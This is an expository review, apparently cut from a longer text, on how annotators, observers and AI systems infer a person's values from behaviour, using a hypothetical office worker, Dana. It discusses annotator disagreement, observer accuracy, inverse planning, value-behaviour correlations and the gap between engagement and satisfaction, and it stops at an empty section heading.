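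Anna's advantage depends on the method rating her as accurate. It estimates her accuracy without knowing the true labels, largely from how well her labels fit everyone else's. If Ben, Carl and most other annotators read long hours as ambition, the method will take ambition as the true label and count Anna's ticks for security as errors. It corrects for individual carelessness but not for a mistake that most annotators share, and it cannot represent a record as having two defensible readings.

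Dawid and Skene's method of combining labels may give poor results even where it beats the alternatives. For *Anti-establishment sentiment on TikTok* (2025), three people who had passed a qualifying test with a perfect score labelled each video. The researchers compared several ways of combining the labels against 103 videos that they had labelled themselves. Dawid and Skene's method did best, with a precision of 0.556, so more than four in ten of the videos it marked as positive were not positive according to the researchers.

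Supporters of perspectivism hold that disagreement between annotators can be informative and that datasets should preserve it. A developer can then train a model on soft labels or train it to predict how different people would label an item. Epstein and colleagues argue for this approach because their annotators disagreed even after training, and Dobrinoiu and colleagues because a majority label hides minority readings. Both groups can still hold that some labels are better than others. If someone labelled the post about disabilities as expressing tradition, for example, the other annotators would have good reason to think that person had misread it.

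Perspectivism works less well when annotators are trying to establish a fact. Dana either fears for her job or doesn't, and a model that perfectly predicts three observers' opinions does not establish which is true. Perspectivism also has no rule for deciding whether an unusual label is an insight or an error. The case for it is therefore much stronger for the values a record expresses to its readers than for the values Dana holds.

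### What the label is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right way to treat disagreement among annotators depends on the role they play. He writes about people who judge language models' outputs to provide training data, but the roles also fit people who label behaviour.

Annotators acting as an *extension* of the developer apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. If they disagree with the developer, they are wrong about what the developer wants. Annotators acting as *evidence* help establish something the developer doesn't know, such as a fact about the world or what a community thinks. When annotators act as an *authority*, their decision counts because of whom they represent, somewhat like a jury's or a legislature's, and the developer should follow it even without being persuaded. Coyne thinks annotators can have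 this authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer consents to it.

| Purpose of the label | Role | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the developer's definition of "security" to more records | Extension | Correct it using labels the developer supplies |
| Find out whether Dana fears for her job | Evidence about a fact | Treat it as a sign of error, and look for better-informed annotators |
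| Find out how people interpret her record | Evidence about people's views | Keep the share of people who gave each label |
| Decide whether an office assistant may act on such labels | Authority | Settle it by a fair procedure among representative people |

According to Coyne, agreement is a suitable test for extension and for evidence about facts, but not for authority or for evidence about people's views, because a representative group should be expected to differ on those. The ValueJudge work is close to extension, so its researchers had good reason to refine the definitions until the labels matched. Epstein and colleagues studied how people perceive posts, so the low correlations are part of their findings and not a defect in the data. The same correlations would be a serious defect in labels meant to establish whether Dana is afraid.

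Coyne finds that annotators play different roles at the leading AI companies. When OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback, it set a target of 75% agreement with its researchers, and it said openly that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. Anthropic let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this role as evidence.

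Developers can also undermine their data by mixing roles. A company that recruits a representative group and then removes everyone who disagrees with its staff no longer has a representative group. Vague instructions cause a related problem because annotators have to guess their role. If they are asked only which value Dana's week shows, one annotator may give a personal impression, another may guess what most people would think, and a third may try to work out what the developer wants. They could agree completely about Dana and still give different labels. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why agreement is often low when people judge language models.

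His framework is harder to apply when labels are reused outside the project that collected them. A dataset of how annotators interpret office workers' records is evidence about the annotators' views. If another developer uses it to decide what Dana values, the labels are treated as evidence of a fact about Dana, which the annotators were not chosen or instructed to provide. The authority role also poorly suits a decision that mainly affects one person. A representative group might legitimately decide whether employers may use such an assistant, but it has little standing to decide whether Dana should want a promotion.

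## How well annotators' labels match the person observed

Annotators can all agree on a label and still be wrong. Dana might stay late because she fears for her job, while every annotator labels her week "achievement" because they have seen the same long hours and share the same idea of what long hours mean. To test whether a label is accurate, researchers need to compare it with something other than more annotators' labels, and every option has a weakness.

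Researchers usually compare annotators' labels with self-reports, often questionnaires about the subjects' values. Subjects know about worries that a camera can't record, but they may describe themselves as they would like to be. Skimina and Cieciuch (2018), in *Value structure and priorities*, consider this a greater risk for values than for personality traits, because values carry more social approval and disapproval.

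Researchers can also check a label against the person's later behaviour, which is harder to embellish than a self-report. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined studies of 44,178 people and found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than the person's own ratings. But an observer can predict behaviour without understanding it. For example, "she is ambitious" and "she is afraid of losing her job" both predict that Dana will stay late next Tuesday, so her staying late doesn't favour either explanation. Researchers would need to observe her when the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as just after she gets a permanent contract. Even that might not settle it, because people don't always act on their values.

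Researchers can also show Dana the label and ask whether it is right. This draws on what she knows about herself and takes less effort than a questionnaire. But she may accept a wrong label because the explanation sounds plausible, or reject a right one because it embarrasses her.

### How observers infer a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed a mathematical model of how people work out what somebody else is trying to do. The observer assumes that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently, and reasons backwards from the actions to the goal using Bayes' rule:

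probability of a goal given the actions ∝ probability of the actions given that goal × probability of the goal beforehand

To get the probability of an action given a goal, the model calculates what it would cost to reach the goal after taking that action. Cheaper routes are more likely, but people sometimes take worse ones:

probability of an action ∝ e^(−β × expected cost of reaching the goal that way)

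The higher β is, the more reliably the person picks the route with the lowest total penalty. In the mazes Baker and colleagues used, a step north, south, east or west carries a penalty of 1, and a diagonal step carries a penalty of √2, or about 1.41.

Suppose Dana gets up from her desk, with the kitchen ten steps to the north and the printer ten steps to the east. For simplicity, assume that each of her first two steps is either north or east, that β is 1, and that the observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely. If she wants the kitchen, starting north has a total cost of 10 and starting east a total cost of 11.41. The model therefore gives a probability of 0.80 that she starts north if she wants the kitchen, and 0.20 if she wants the printer. After one step north, the observer is 80% sure that she is going to the kitchen, and after two steps north, 94% sure.

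Baker and colleagues tested the model on people who watched animated figures move through simple mazes towards possible goals. Participants judged the figure's goal while it was moving in one experiment, judged it in hindsight in another, and predicted what the figure would do next in a third. They compared versions of the model in which the figure could change its goal or visit another place on the way, as well as a simple rule based on its latest movements. They report that such models predict people's judgements "with surprising quantitative accuracy", and that people are flexible about the kinds of goal they consider.

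A good fit shows that observers' reasoning roughly matches the model, but not that their answers are right. In a maze, observers can see every wall, can assume that the figure knows the layout, and only have to infer its destination. A person's general preferences are closer to values than a destination is. Baker and colleagues sketched a fuller theory in which goals depend on those preferences, but they did not build or test it.

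The model also explains how annotators can agree about Dana without having learned anything about her. If ambition, fear and avoidance all make four late evenings equally likely, seeing those evenings does not change the probability of each motive. An annotator who believed that 60% of people who stay late are ambitious will still put the probability at 60% after watching her week. If the other annotators started with similar beliefs, they will all tick "achievement".

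### Friends and strangers

People who know someone well can judge that person's values moderately accurately, at least when compared with the person's own ratings. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) found a median correlation between self-ratings and others' ratings of 0.47 for four broad groups of values and 0.51 for the Big Five personality traits. After correction for measurement error, both medians were above 0.65.

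W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* converts such correlations into rates of correct answers. If observers sort people into high and low halves on a trait, a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to 65 correct answers in 100, while guessing gives 50. By the same conversion, 0.47 corresponds to 73 or 74.

Agreement is lower for single values. Skimina and Cieciuch had 422 Poles, in pairs of mostly friends, couples and relatives, rate their own and each other's values on Schwartz's list of 19. The correlations between self-ratings and the other person's ratings averaged 0.35. They were 0.41 for personal security and 0.38 for achievement, but only 0.20 for dependability and 0.17 for face, which could also explain Dana's late evenings. People also thought achievement was more important to the other person than that person did. It ranked sixth of the 19 values in their ratings of each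 other and ninth in their self-ratings. Either people are modest about their ambition or those close to them overestimate it.

Annotators are usually strangers, and strangers do worse. Connelly and Ones quote figures for personality traits from an earlier review by Connolly and colleagues:

| Trait | Correlation between strangers' ratings and self-ratings |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 |
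| Openness to experience | 0.22 |
| Emotional stability | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 |

Strangers can see whether somebody is outgoing or hard-working, but they can hardly tell how much that person worries. A stranger would therefore notice Dana's diligence and miss her fear. Values may be even harder to judge than traits. Skimina and Cieciuch cite a 2016 study by McDonald and Letzring in which participants thought values were more visible than traits but judged the traits more accurately.

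Showing annotators more of the same record would probably help only a little. Connelly and Ones found that accuracy improved somewhat when people interacted with the subject more often, but improved substantially only when they had a close relationship. The type of record also matters. Two strangers' ratings correlated at 0.28 to 0.48, depending on the trait, when they judged people from video with sound, and at 0.09 to 0.23 when they judged from text or electronic messages. Each correlation for text or messages is based on only three or four groups of subjects.

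Nor can a developer make up for this by hiring more strangers. If r is each annotator's correlation with the self-report and a is the correlation between two annotators, the average of k annotators has this correlation with the self-report:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × a))

With r = 0.15 and a = 0.30, ten annotators together reach 0.25, and an unlimited number would reach only 0.27. As with majority voting, adding annotators does not remove the mistakes they share.

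A developer might instead give annotators better information, such as the subject's own account of what matters to them. In *Information quality in personality judgment*, 344 students who didn't know one another rated each other's personalities. Some told the others three things that were very important to them in life, and the rest shared three facts that set them apart. Participants believed the information about values was more relevant, but it didn't clearly make their ratings more accurate overall. The students were judging traits, so the result might differ for judgments of values.

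### Emotions as a test case

Emotion researchers have compared third-party and first-person labels for the same behaviour. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, had 179 people play customers with a problem and write to what appeared to be a chatbot. Student workers wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad mood. Afterwards, participants labelled the emotions in their own first conversation. Three outside annotators labelled one conversation per participant, 838 messages in all.

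The outside annotators agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) much more than they agreed with the participant (0.21 on average). They agreed almost perfectly about gratitude, with a kappa of 0.96, probably because they looked for words such as "thank you". But in 56% of the cases where the annotator or the participant reported gratitude, only the annotator did, apparently because the customers were often just being polite. Annotators often missed fear, which only the participant reported in more than 70% of cases.

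The participants were acting out invented problems, which may have widened the gap, but a study of real social media posts found a similar one. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from the 123 people who wrote them and asked these people to label the emotions each post expressed, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

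| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People who differed in at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Annotators similar to the writers did slightly but significantly better. The language models, from 2023 and 2024, found more of the emotions the writers reported, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those of similar annotators. Li and colleagues asked writers what their posts expressed, not what they had felt at the time, so annotators often missed even what the writers thought they had put into words.

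These errors carry over to models trained on observers' labels. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on speakers' ratings of their own emotions. Both sets of ratings covered valence, from negative to positive, and activation, from calm to excited. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for identical ratings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On a set of unscripted monologues, an audio model scored 0.48 against observers' activation ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own. The models did better on the speakers' valence ratings, scoring between 0.26 and 0.32.

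Predictions were much better when the speaker was talking about something personally important. On the most significant monologues, the best model reached 0.8 for valence, and on the least significant ones the scores were close to zero. But the best model was a general-purpose language model that the researchers had not trained on the podcast ratings, and they had used the same model to rate how significant each monologue was. The dataset also has only 273 monologues across five levels of significance. The result is therefore promising as a guide to which records to label, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from annotators' labels. Door records from Dana's office would presumably count as insignificant by this standard, while a message to a friend about the coming redundancies would not.

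El-Tawil and colleagues also used recordings of acted conversations whose speakers had rated themselves after watching the video. Agreement between the speakers' valence ratings and outsiders' was 0.78, compared with 0.30 to 0.35 for the monologues, where speakers had rated themselves straight after talking. Acting may explain part of the difference, but watching a recording also puts speakers in the position of an observer. If Dana labelled footage of her own week, she too might see a hard-working woman and tick "achievement".

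The gap may be larger or smaller for values than for emotions. Values last longer, so annotators can look for them across months of records. Self-report is also a worse criterion for values, because people can be wrong for years about why they work so hard but are seldom mistaken when they say they are annoyed. The gap probably has the same cause in both cases. Observers rely on cues they can all see, so they tend to agree with one another more than with the subject.

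### Mistaking circumstances for character

Observers often attribute people's actions to their character even when circumstances would explain them equally well, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In inverse planning, where an observer infers a person's goal from their actions, the inferred goal depends on what the observer believes about the environment. An annotator who overlooks the person's circumstances may therefore label the wrong goal.

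Suppose an annotator thinks that 30% of office workers are strongly ambitious. In an ordinary month, the annotator expects 60% of ambitious workers and 10% of the others to stay late four evenings out of five. Seeing Dana do so raises the probability that she is ambitious to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

But it is the end of the financial year, when 90% of ambitious workers and 80% of the others stay late, so the probability that she is ambitious is only 0.33, hardly more than before the annotator saw the record. An annotator who answers 0.72 without knowing about the deadline has made a reasonable inference from incomplete information, but one who knows about it and still answers 0.72 commits the attribution error. A developer can supply the missing information by adding the firm's calendar and her colleagues' hours to the record. The attribution error is harder to prevent,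 though the form could ask annotators, before they choose a value, to consider what else might have kept her at work.

This habit differs between cultures. In a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, American adults explained the actions of people they knew more by character, while Hindu adults in India referred more to roles, relationships and circumstances. The difference was much smaller among young children, which suggests that people learn their culture's way of explaining behaviour as they grow up. Annotators from one country might therefore write "ambition" for Dana's week where annotators from another would write "her manager expects it". Annotators within each group could agree closely with each other, so a developer who recruited only one group would not see the other explanation.

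### Assuming that others are like oneself

Annotators may also fill gaps in the record with their own values, as Epstein and colleagues suspected of some people who labelled social media posts. *Trait-Specificity Versus Global Positivity* (Thielmann, Rau and Locke, 2022) tested this tendency in two studies with 2,287 and 3,563 participants. Each participant rated ten strangers, and the researchers compared the average rating with the participant's self-rating. Using ten strangers made it unlikely that the participant really resembled all of them.

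The effect could also arise because kind people rate both themselves and everyone else favourably. When the researchers corrected for this, the effect became considerably smaller but did not disappear, and it remained mainly for traits closely connected to values. Earlier studies that Thielmann and colleagues summarise show the same pattern without this correction. In those studies, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and of others was 0.42 for honesty-humility and 0.29 for openness, but at most 0.12 for the other four traits in the same model.

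Lack of information alone doesn't seem to explain why people assume that others are like them. If it did, the assumption should be strongest for traits that are hard to see, yet people show little tendency to assume that others share their emotional stability, which is one of those traits. Thielmann and colleagues think it more likely that people want others to share their values. If so, value labels are especially prone to this error, and a fuller record of Dana's week might not remove it. Knowing the person may help, since the agreement in Skimina and Cieciuch's pairs barely changed when the researchers controlled for the observer's own values.

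In a mixed group of annotators, assumed similarity at least produces disagreement that a developer can notice. If they are all ambitious young freelancers, they may all see ambition in Dana, and their high agreement will hide the error.

### A month of conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot that has talked with someone for weeks has far more information about them than an annotator with door records. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied 20 people in their twenties who chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions were to act like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants also completed a 57-question survey on Schwartz's 19 values. An AI model then answered the same survey for each person, using only their chats, and gave a reason for every answer.

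Participants examined what the AI had inferred in a two-hour interview, and 13 of the 20 finished the study agreeing that AI can understand human values. But on the survey's scale from 1 to 6, the AI's answer matched the participant's exactly only 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two surveys filled in at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the AI had learned something about the participants, but much less than "understand" implies.

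The AI did best on values that come up naturally in conversation. For achievement, 46% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 24% for personal security and 19% for face. One participant told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the AI gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed. She had given herself 3, because she didn't much care what other people thought of her. Another participant mentioned a cheap kebab, and the AI cited this as evidence that he did not value wealth.

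Participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own survey and which from the AI. Fifteen found their survey's chart more accurate and five chose the AI's, so at least eight of the 13 who thought AI can understand human values preferred their own survey. The two answers are compatible, since an AI may partly understand a person, but a general belief about AI is a poor measure of whether a particular profile is right.

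When a profile convinces someone, that is evidence of its accuracy only to the extent that an inaccurate profile would have been less likely to convince them. Suppose an accurate profile would convince 80% of people, and a fluent but inaccurate one would convince 60%. If someone is convinced, the odds that the profile is accurate increase by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%.

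Another part of the study gives some idea of how easily people accept a wrong profile. Participants rated how much an AI's answers to five questions sounded like them, without knowing how the AI had produced the answers. Answers based on their chats averaged between 4.80 and 4.95 out of 6, depending on the type of question. Answers written from opposite values averaged between 2.27 and 3.10, so people could usually recognise a profile that was badly wrong. But answers based on random values still averaged between 3.35 and 3.70, partly because they were pleasant and general enough to suit many people. The ratings also reflected style as well as content, so a familiar way of writing could make a wrong opinion sound right.

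Explanations make it even harder to interpret a participant's agreement with the AI's ratings. One participant had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable 5 out of 6. The AI rated it 2 because he had never talked about it. After reading the explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as a case of trusting a machine too readily, since the AI had taken his silence as evidence that he didn't care. But the same man conceded that the AI sometimes described his real position better than his own answers had, and other participants found that they had misread survey questions. So when the AI's rating differs from the survey answer, the AI is not always wrong.

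Persuasion and genuine correction look the same on the day of the interview. Participants could retake the survey some weeks later, without seeing the explanations again, to help tell the two apart. For Dana, a better test than asking whether "achievement" is right would be to show her equally well-written explanations based on achievement, security and avoiding home, and see whether she consistently prefers one.

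### Checking labels against people who hold the value

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asks people how similar a text is to their own thoughts, rather than which value it expresses. It separately measures their values with a standard Schwartz questionnaire. If people who care more about achievement find the text more similar to their own thoughts, the researchers link the text to achievement.

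Han and colleagues first tested samples from two existing datasets in this way. ValueNet contains descriptions of social behaviour that people had labelled with values, and FULCRA contains texts that a language model had labelled. Only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items matched their original labels. The researchers conclude that most of the other labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes.

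That conclusion goes too far. A text can express a value without appealing to people who hold it. "I stayed until midnight to perfect the budget" expresses achievement, but many ambitious people would think it a waste of an evening. Agreement with a single sentence is also unlikely to correlate strongly with something as broad as a Schwartz value. The test does show that annotators' labels are a poor guide to who would agree with a text. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the value a text is labelled as expressing as evidence of the values a person holds.

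Han and colleagues then used the method to build a new dataset from 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, online forums or an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five different answers to each question, and an average of 46 people rated each of the 520 question-and-answer pairs. The researchers kept a link between a pair and a value if the correlation was statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction. They kept 549 of the 5,200 possible links with Schwartz's ten values. With 46 people, a correlation that strong arises by chance about 4% of the time, so about 220 links would have met the criteria even if none were real. Repeating the ratings with new participants would show which links replicate.

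A developer could adapt the method to behaviour by measuring the values of several hundred office workers and recording how often they stay late. If staying late were associated more with security than with achievement, annotators who routinely tick "achievement" would have to change their minds. The method still relies on self-reported values, and it describes office workers in general, so Dana could be one of the ambitious minority.

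## How closely behaviour follows values

Suppose an observer recorded everything Dana did and described all of it correctly. The observer could still learn no more about her values than her behaviour reveals. If a label's only information about a value comes from one behaviour, two correlations multiply:

correlation of label with value = (correlation of label with behaviour) × (correlation of behaviour with value)

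If an annotator's label correlates with behaviour at 0.8, behaviour correlates with the value at 0.3, and the label depends on the value only through behaviour, then the label correlates with the value at 0.24. Perfect annotators would raise that only to 0.3.

### Values and reported behaviour

Psychologists usually choose behaviours that ought to express a value, ask people how often they do them, and compare the answers with a values questionnaire. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz found strong links for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Most of the values that might explain Dana's late evenings are in the last group.

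Young and West (2010), in *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*, say that the participants were a convenience sample of undergraduates and that the strongest correlations, between values and whole sets of behaviours, exceeded 0.62. Participants reported their own behaviour, which may inflate the link, since people who think of themselves as traditional may overestimate how often they observe traditions. But Young and West also say that the association remained strong when partners or peers rated the behaviour instead.

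The wording of such lists may also strengthen the link between values and behaviour, because an item can include a motive as well as an action. For example, researchers have used "Try to impress my boss by working extra hard" as an item for achievement. Dana knows whether she is trying to impress her boss, but her door records show only that she works hard.

Schwartz later led a study of 1,857 people in four countries that examined trade-offs between values. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), the study found that values on one side of Schwartz's circle promote a behaviour, while those on the opposite side inhibit it. Two of Dana's colleagues could therefore care equally about success but work different hours because one cares more about helping the family at home. In *Values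 and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 18 of the 19 values correlated significantly with the behaviours chosen for them, but only 11 correlated more strongly with those behaviours than with the ones chosen for other values.

Ordinary behaviour reveals less about people's values. Skimina and colleagues asked 703 Poles how often they had done each of 209 everyday acts in the past year, such as gardening or going to a casino, and measured their values two weeks later. Nobody had picked the acts for their connection to values, and most correlations were weak. The highest was 0.37, between tradition and following religious programmes on radio or television. No act correlated with achievement at more than 0.21 in either direction, though the list contained hardly anything people do at work.

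Combining the ten acts that correlated best with each value gave correlations from 0.25 to 0.45, with a mean of 0.32. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers selected the acts and tested the combination on the same people. Even if none of the 209 acts were related to a value, the ten that correlated best by chance in a sample this size would together reach about 0.28 if they were independent of one another, and less if they overlapped. The 0.45 for tradition and for independent thought is well above that, but the 0.25 for face and the 0.28 for personal security may be mostly due to chance.

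Young and West tested whether values predict what people do years later. They asked 2,196 pupils in the Glasgow area about their values and their smoking, drinking and drug use at 15, then asked 1,256 of them about substance use again at 18 or 19. At 15, pupils who rejected authority were more likely to smoke, drink and use drugs. After they adjusted for the pupils' backgrounds and earlier use, only two of eight values predicted later use, and only marginally. This adjustment may be too strict, since the pupils' values could have influenced their substance use at 15.

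Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that one overall correlation hides differences between people. They estimated the correlation separately at different levels of a value's importance and found that it was stronger among people who cared a lot about the value than among those who cared little. This held even for behaviour that circumstances strongly constrain, such as the share of spending that goes on clothes and shoes. If security matters greatly to Dana, her behaviour may therefore reveal it better than the average correlation suggests. However, the behaviour was again self-reported, and people who feel strongly about a value may also be keener to describe themselves as living by it. An annotator also can't tell in advance whether the link is strong for Dana.

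### Asking people while they act

In a second study by Skimina and colleagues, an app prompted 374 Poles seven times a day for a week to write down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, so they didn't have to remember a whole year. Participants also said whether they had chosen the activity, and rated how important each of nine aims had been to them while doing it. The aims stood for values. Being better than others, for example, stood for achievement. The researchers distinguish these momentary priorities from a person's lasting values, because someone who cares about success doesn't pursue it all day.

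Some activities had a clear meaning, such as watching television, which was mostly about enjoyment. Working was much less clear, even though the researchers analysed only work that people said they had chosen to do. Of the strong links between working and an aim, 36% were to helping a stranger, 21% to doing what someone else expected and 15% to being better than others. Skimina and colleagues suspect that many participants took "help someone you did not know" to mean roughly "do what I am supposed to do". The security question was about avoiding danger, so Dana might have scored low on it even if she spent the whole evening worrying about redundancy.

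Working is an example of what other researchers call a value-ambivalent behaviour, one that people perform for opposed reasons. If ambitious people stay late to get ahead and obedient people stay late because their manager expects it, staying late may correlate with neither value even though everyone is acting on one. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that people ignore their values, but an observer still cannot infer why someone stayed late from the behaviour alone.

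### What comes between a value and an act

*Data for IRL*, a post from a summer research programme in Switzerland, categorises the ways behaviour can mislead a system that uses inverse reinforcement learning. People may plan badly or hold false beliefs, and the record of their behaviour may be too short or lack important details. Norms, temptation and manipulation can also lead people to act against their values. Annotators face the same obstacles and can also make their own errors of judgement.

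The post illustrates false beliefs with a walker who wants to get somewhere quickly but takes the long way because they don't know about a shortcut. If the long route takes 20 minutes and the shortcut 12, a system that assumes the walker knows both routes and chooses sensibly must conclude that something along the long route is worth at least eight minutes to them. Similarly, Dana may believe that her firm promotes whoever stays longest. An observer who knows that hours don't affect promotion, and assumes she knows it too, will have to invent another reason she stays late, such as enjoying the quiet.

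People can also plan badly even when their beliefs are accurate. *Data for IRL* gives the example of a person who avoids risk and so turns down the option that is better by their own standards. Dana might dislike her job but never apply elsewhere because she gives too much weight to what could go wrong. A system that assumes she plans well will infer that she prefers the job. The formal impossibility result concerns this difficulty of separating wants from errors. One reader, Erik, replied that bad planning and people's ignorance were the central obstacles, and the post's author agreed that they seemed the hardest. Ignorance is easier to investigate, because an assistant can ask Dana how she thinks promotions work.

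Sometimes a person has no better option. Participants in the app study described 4,254 of their 13,873 activities, or 31%, as imposed by someone else or by circumstances. Skimina and colleagues excluded these activities, assuming that they don't reflect people's true values. Door records don't distinguish an evening Dana chose to work from one her manager demanded. Her staying when told to still reveals something, since she didn't resign instead, but it may show only that she needs a salary.

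Many plans are also too long for an observer to see in full. In one diagram in *Data for IRL*, a short stretch of a path is consistent with a reward in any of six places. A week of Dana's evenings could similarly be part of a plan to become a partner, save for a house or leave with a good reference. A record may also omit the detail that explains the plan. The post describes an agent that must fetch a key before it can open a chest. When the record doesn't show whether the agent has the key, a standard algorithm wrongly infers a reward along the way. A related algorithm does much better in that case but doesn't solve the general problem. Similarly, if Dana must stay employed until her residence permit is renewed in March and the record omits the permit, her diligence looks like devotion to the firm.

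Social norms may explain why some values have weaker links with behaviour than others. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that people under pressure to behave in a certain way do so whether or not they hold the corresponding value. Few people feel obliged to seek excitement, so those who seek it are probably following their own inclination. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* mentions a study that linked values to empathy much more strongly among men than among women, who are expected to be empathetic. The research summary in the University of Helsinki's *self presentation and values* describes a similar influence of conformity on behaviour measured without self-reports, including through peers' reports of altruism and decisions in economic games. If everyone in Dana's office stays late, her late evenings are less informative about her values than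 they would be in an office that empties at five, and the most informative evening may be the one when she doesn't stay.

### When more engagement means less satisfaction

When people give in to temptation, their behaviour doesn't reflect their values, and more data of the same kind can't correct this. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Online platforms make the same inference when they treat the time people spend on them as a measure of what people want.

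The researchers model a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one reacts only to the current item, such as a post or video. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. The considered one thinks ahead, decides whether to visit the platform at all, and decides whether to stay whenever the impulsive one isn't interested. Four quantities determine what happens:

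- v is the average worth of an item to the considered self.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to impulse, which the researchers call its "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the considered self is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user gets nothing from the content but remains for as long as items keep appealing to impulse, which is p/(1 − p) more items on average, each costing W. Adding the phases gives

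satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected satisfaction is negative, the considered self stays away and both figures are zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Length of visit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
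| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these visits last ten items, but one user gains 10 and the other gains nothing. A platform that sees only the length of visits can't tell them apart. If the platform can change only the moreishness, the setting that maximises time on the platform always leaves the user with zero satisfaction. Raising the moreishness further makes the user quit abruptly.

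The platform in the model tries to satisfy its users but fails because it misinterprets their behaviour. When content that is harder to put down is also more worthwhile, satisfaction and time spent rise together up to a point, then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to chips and some to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

In Dana's case, the platform could be her inbox. She finishes the work that matters to her by six, but she replies to each new message and doesn't leave until eight. An assistant that took the two extra hours as a sign of interest would bring her more messages. Under the model, better evidence of what she values may be the decisions she makes in advance, when no message is in front of her, such as booking a class for half past six.

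This theoretical model shows that engagement and satisfaction can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that people correctly predict how satisfying a visit will be on average, which may not hold for someone who regrets every evening online. Most importantly, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Most people would probably agree with that choice in the case of the chips, but it doesn't come from the data. If Dana plans every January to work less but is happiest when absorbed in a budget at seven, her considered self may not be the better judge.

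### Different values for different people

People also adjust their behaviour to whoever is watching. The sociologist Erving Goffman described social life as a performance in which people present different "fronts" to different audiences. Koo and colleagues measured something similar in 79 private chat histories from 18 people. Their system, Value Faces, used most of the conversations in each history to build a profile of the values the person expressed in that relationship. It then matched the remaining conversations to relationships using only the conversations' value ratings, and was correct 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing.

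Before seeing their profiles, participants also said in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. Their choices matched the system's 71.2% of the time, excluding neutral answers. The questions covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones might well be lower.

The shifts are real but modest, and performance is only one explanation. One participant's messages expressed more power and less benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member, which he attributed to the two roles. Another scored high on achievement in a group for finishing video games as fast as possible, where there was little else to talk about. A third said he valued achievement far more than it appeared from his chats. Koo and colleagues warn against treating the values people express as a rough measure of the values they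 hold.

The same value could also mean different things in different relationships. For one participant, security meant cautious wording when she asked one colleague for permission, and worries about data privacy when she wrote to another. Some of what mattered most to participants never appeared in the chats. One man texted his friends but called his father about anything serious. If Dana did the same, her messages might express achievement to her manager and hedonism to her friends, and she might mention her fear of redundancy only when she called her sister.

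### What to record

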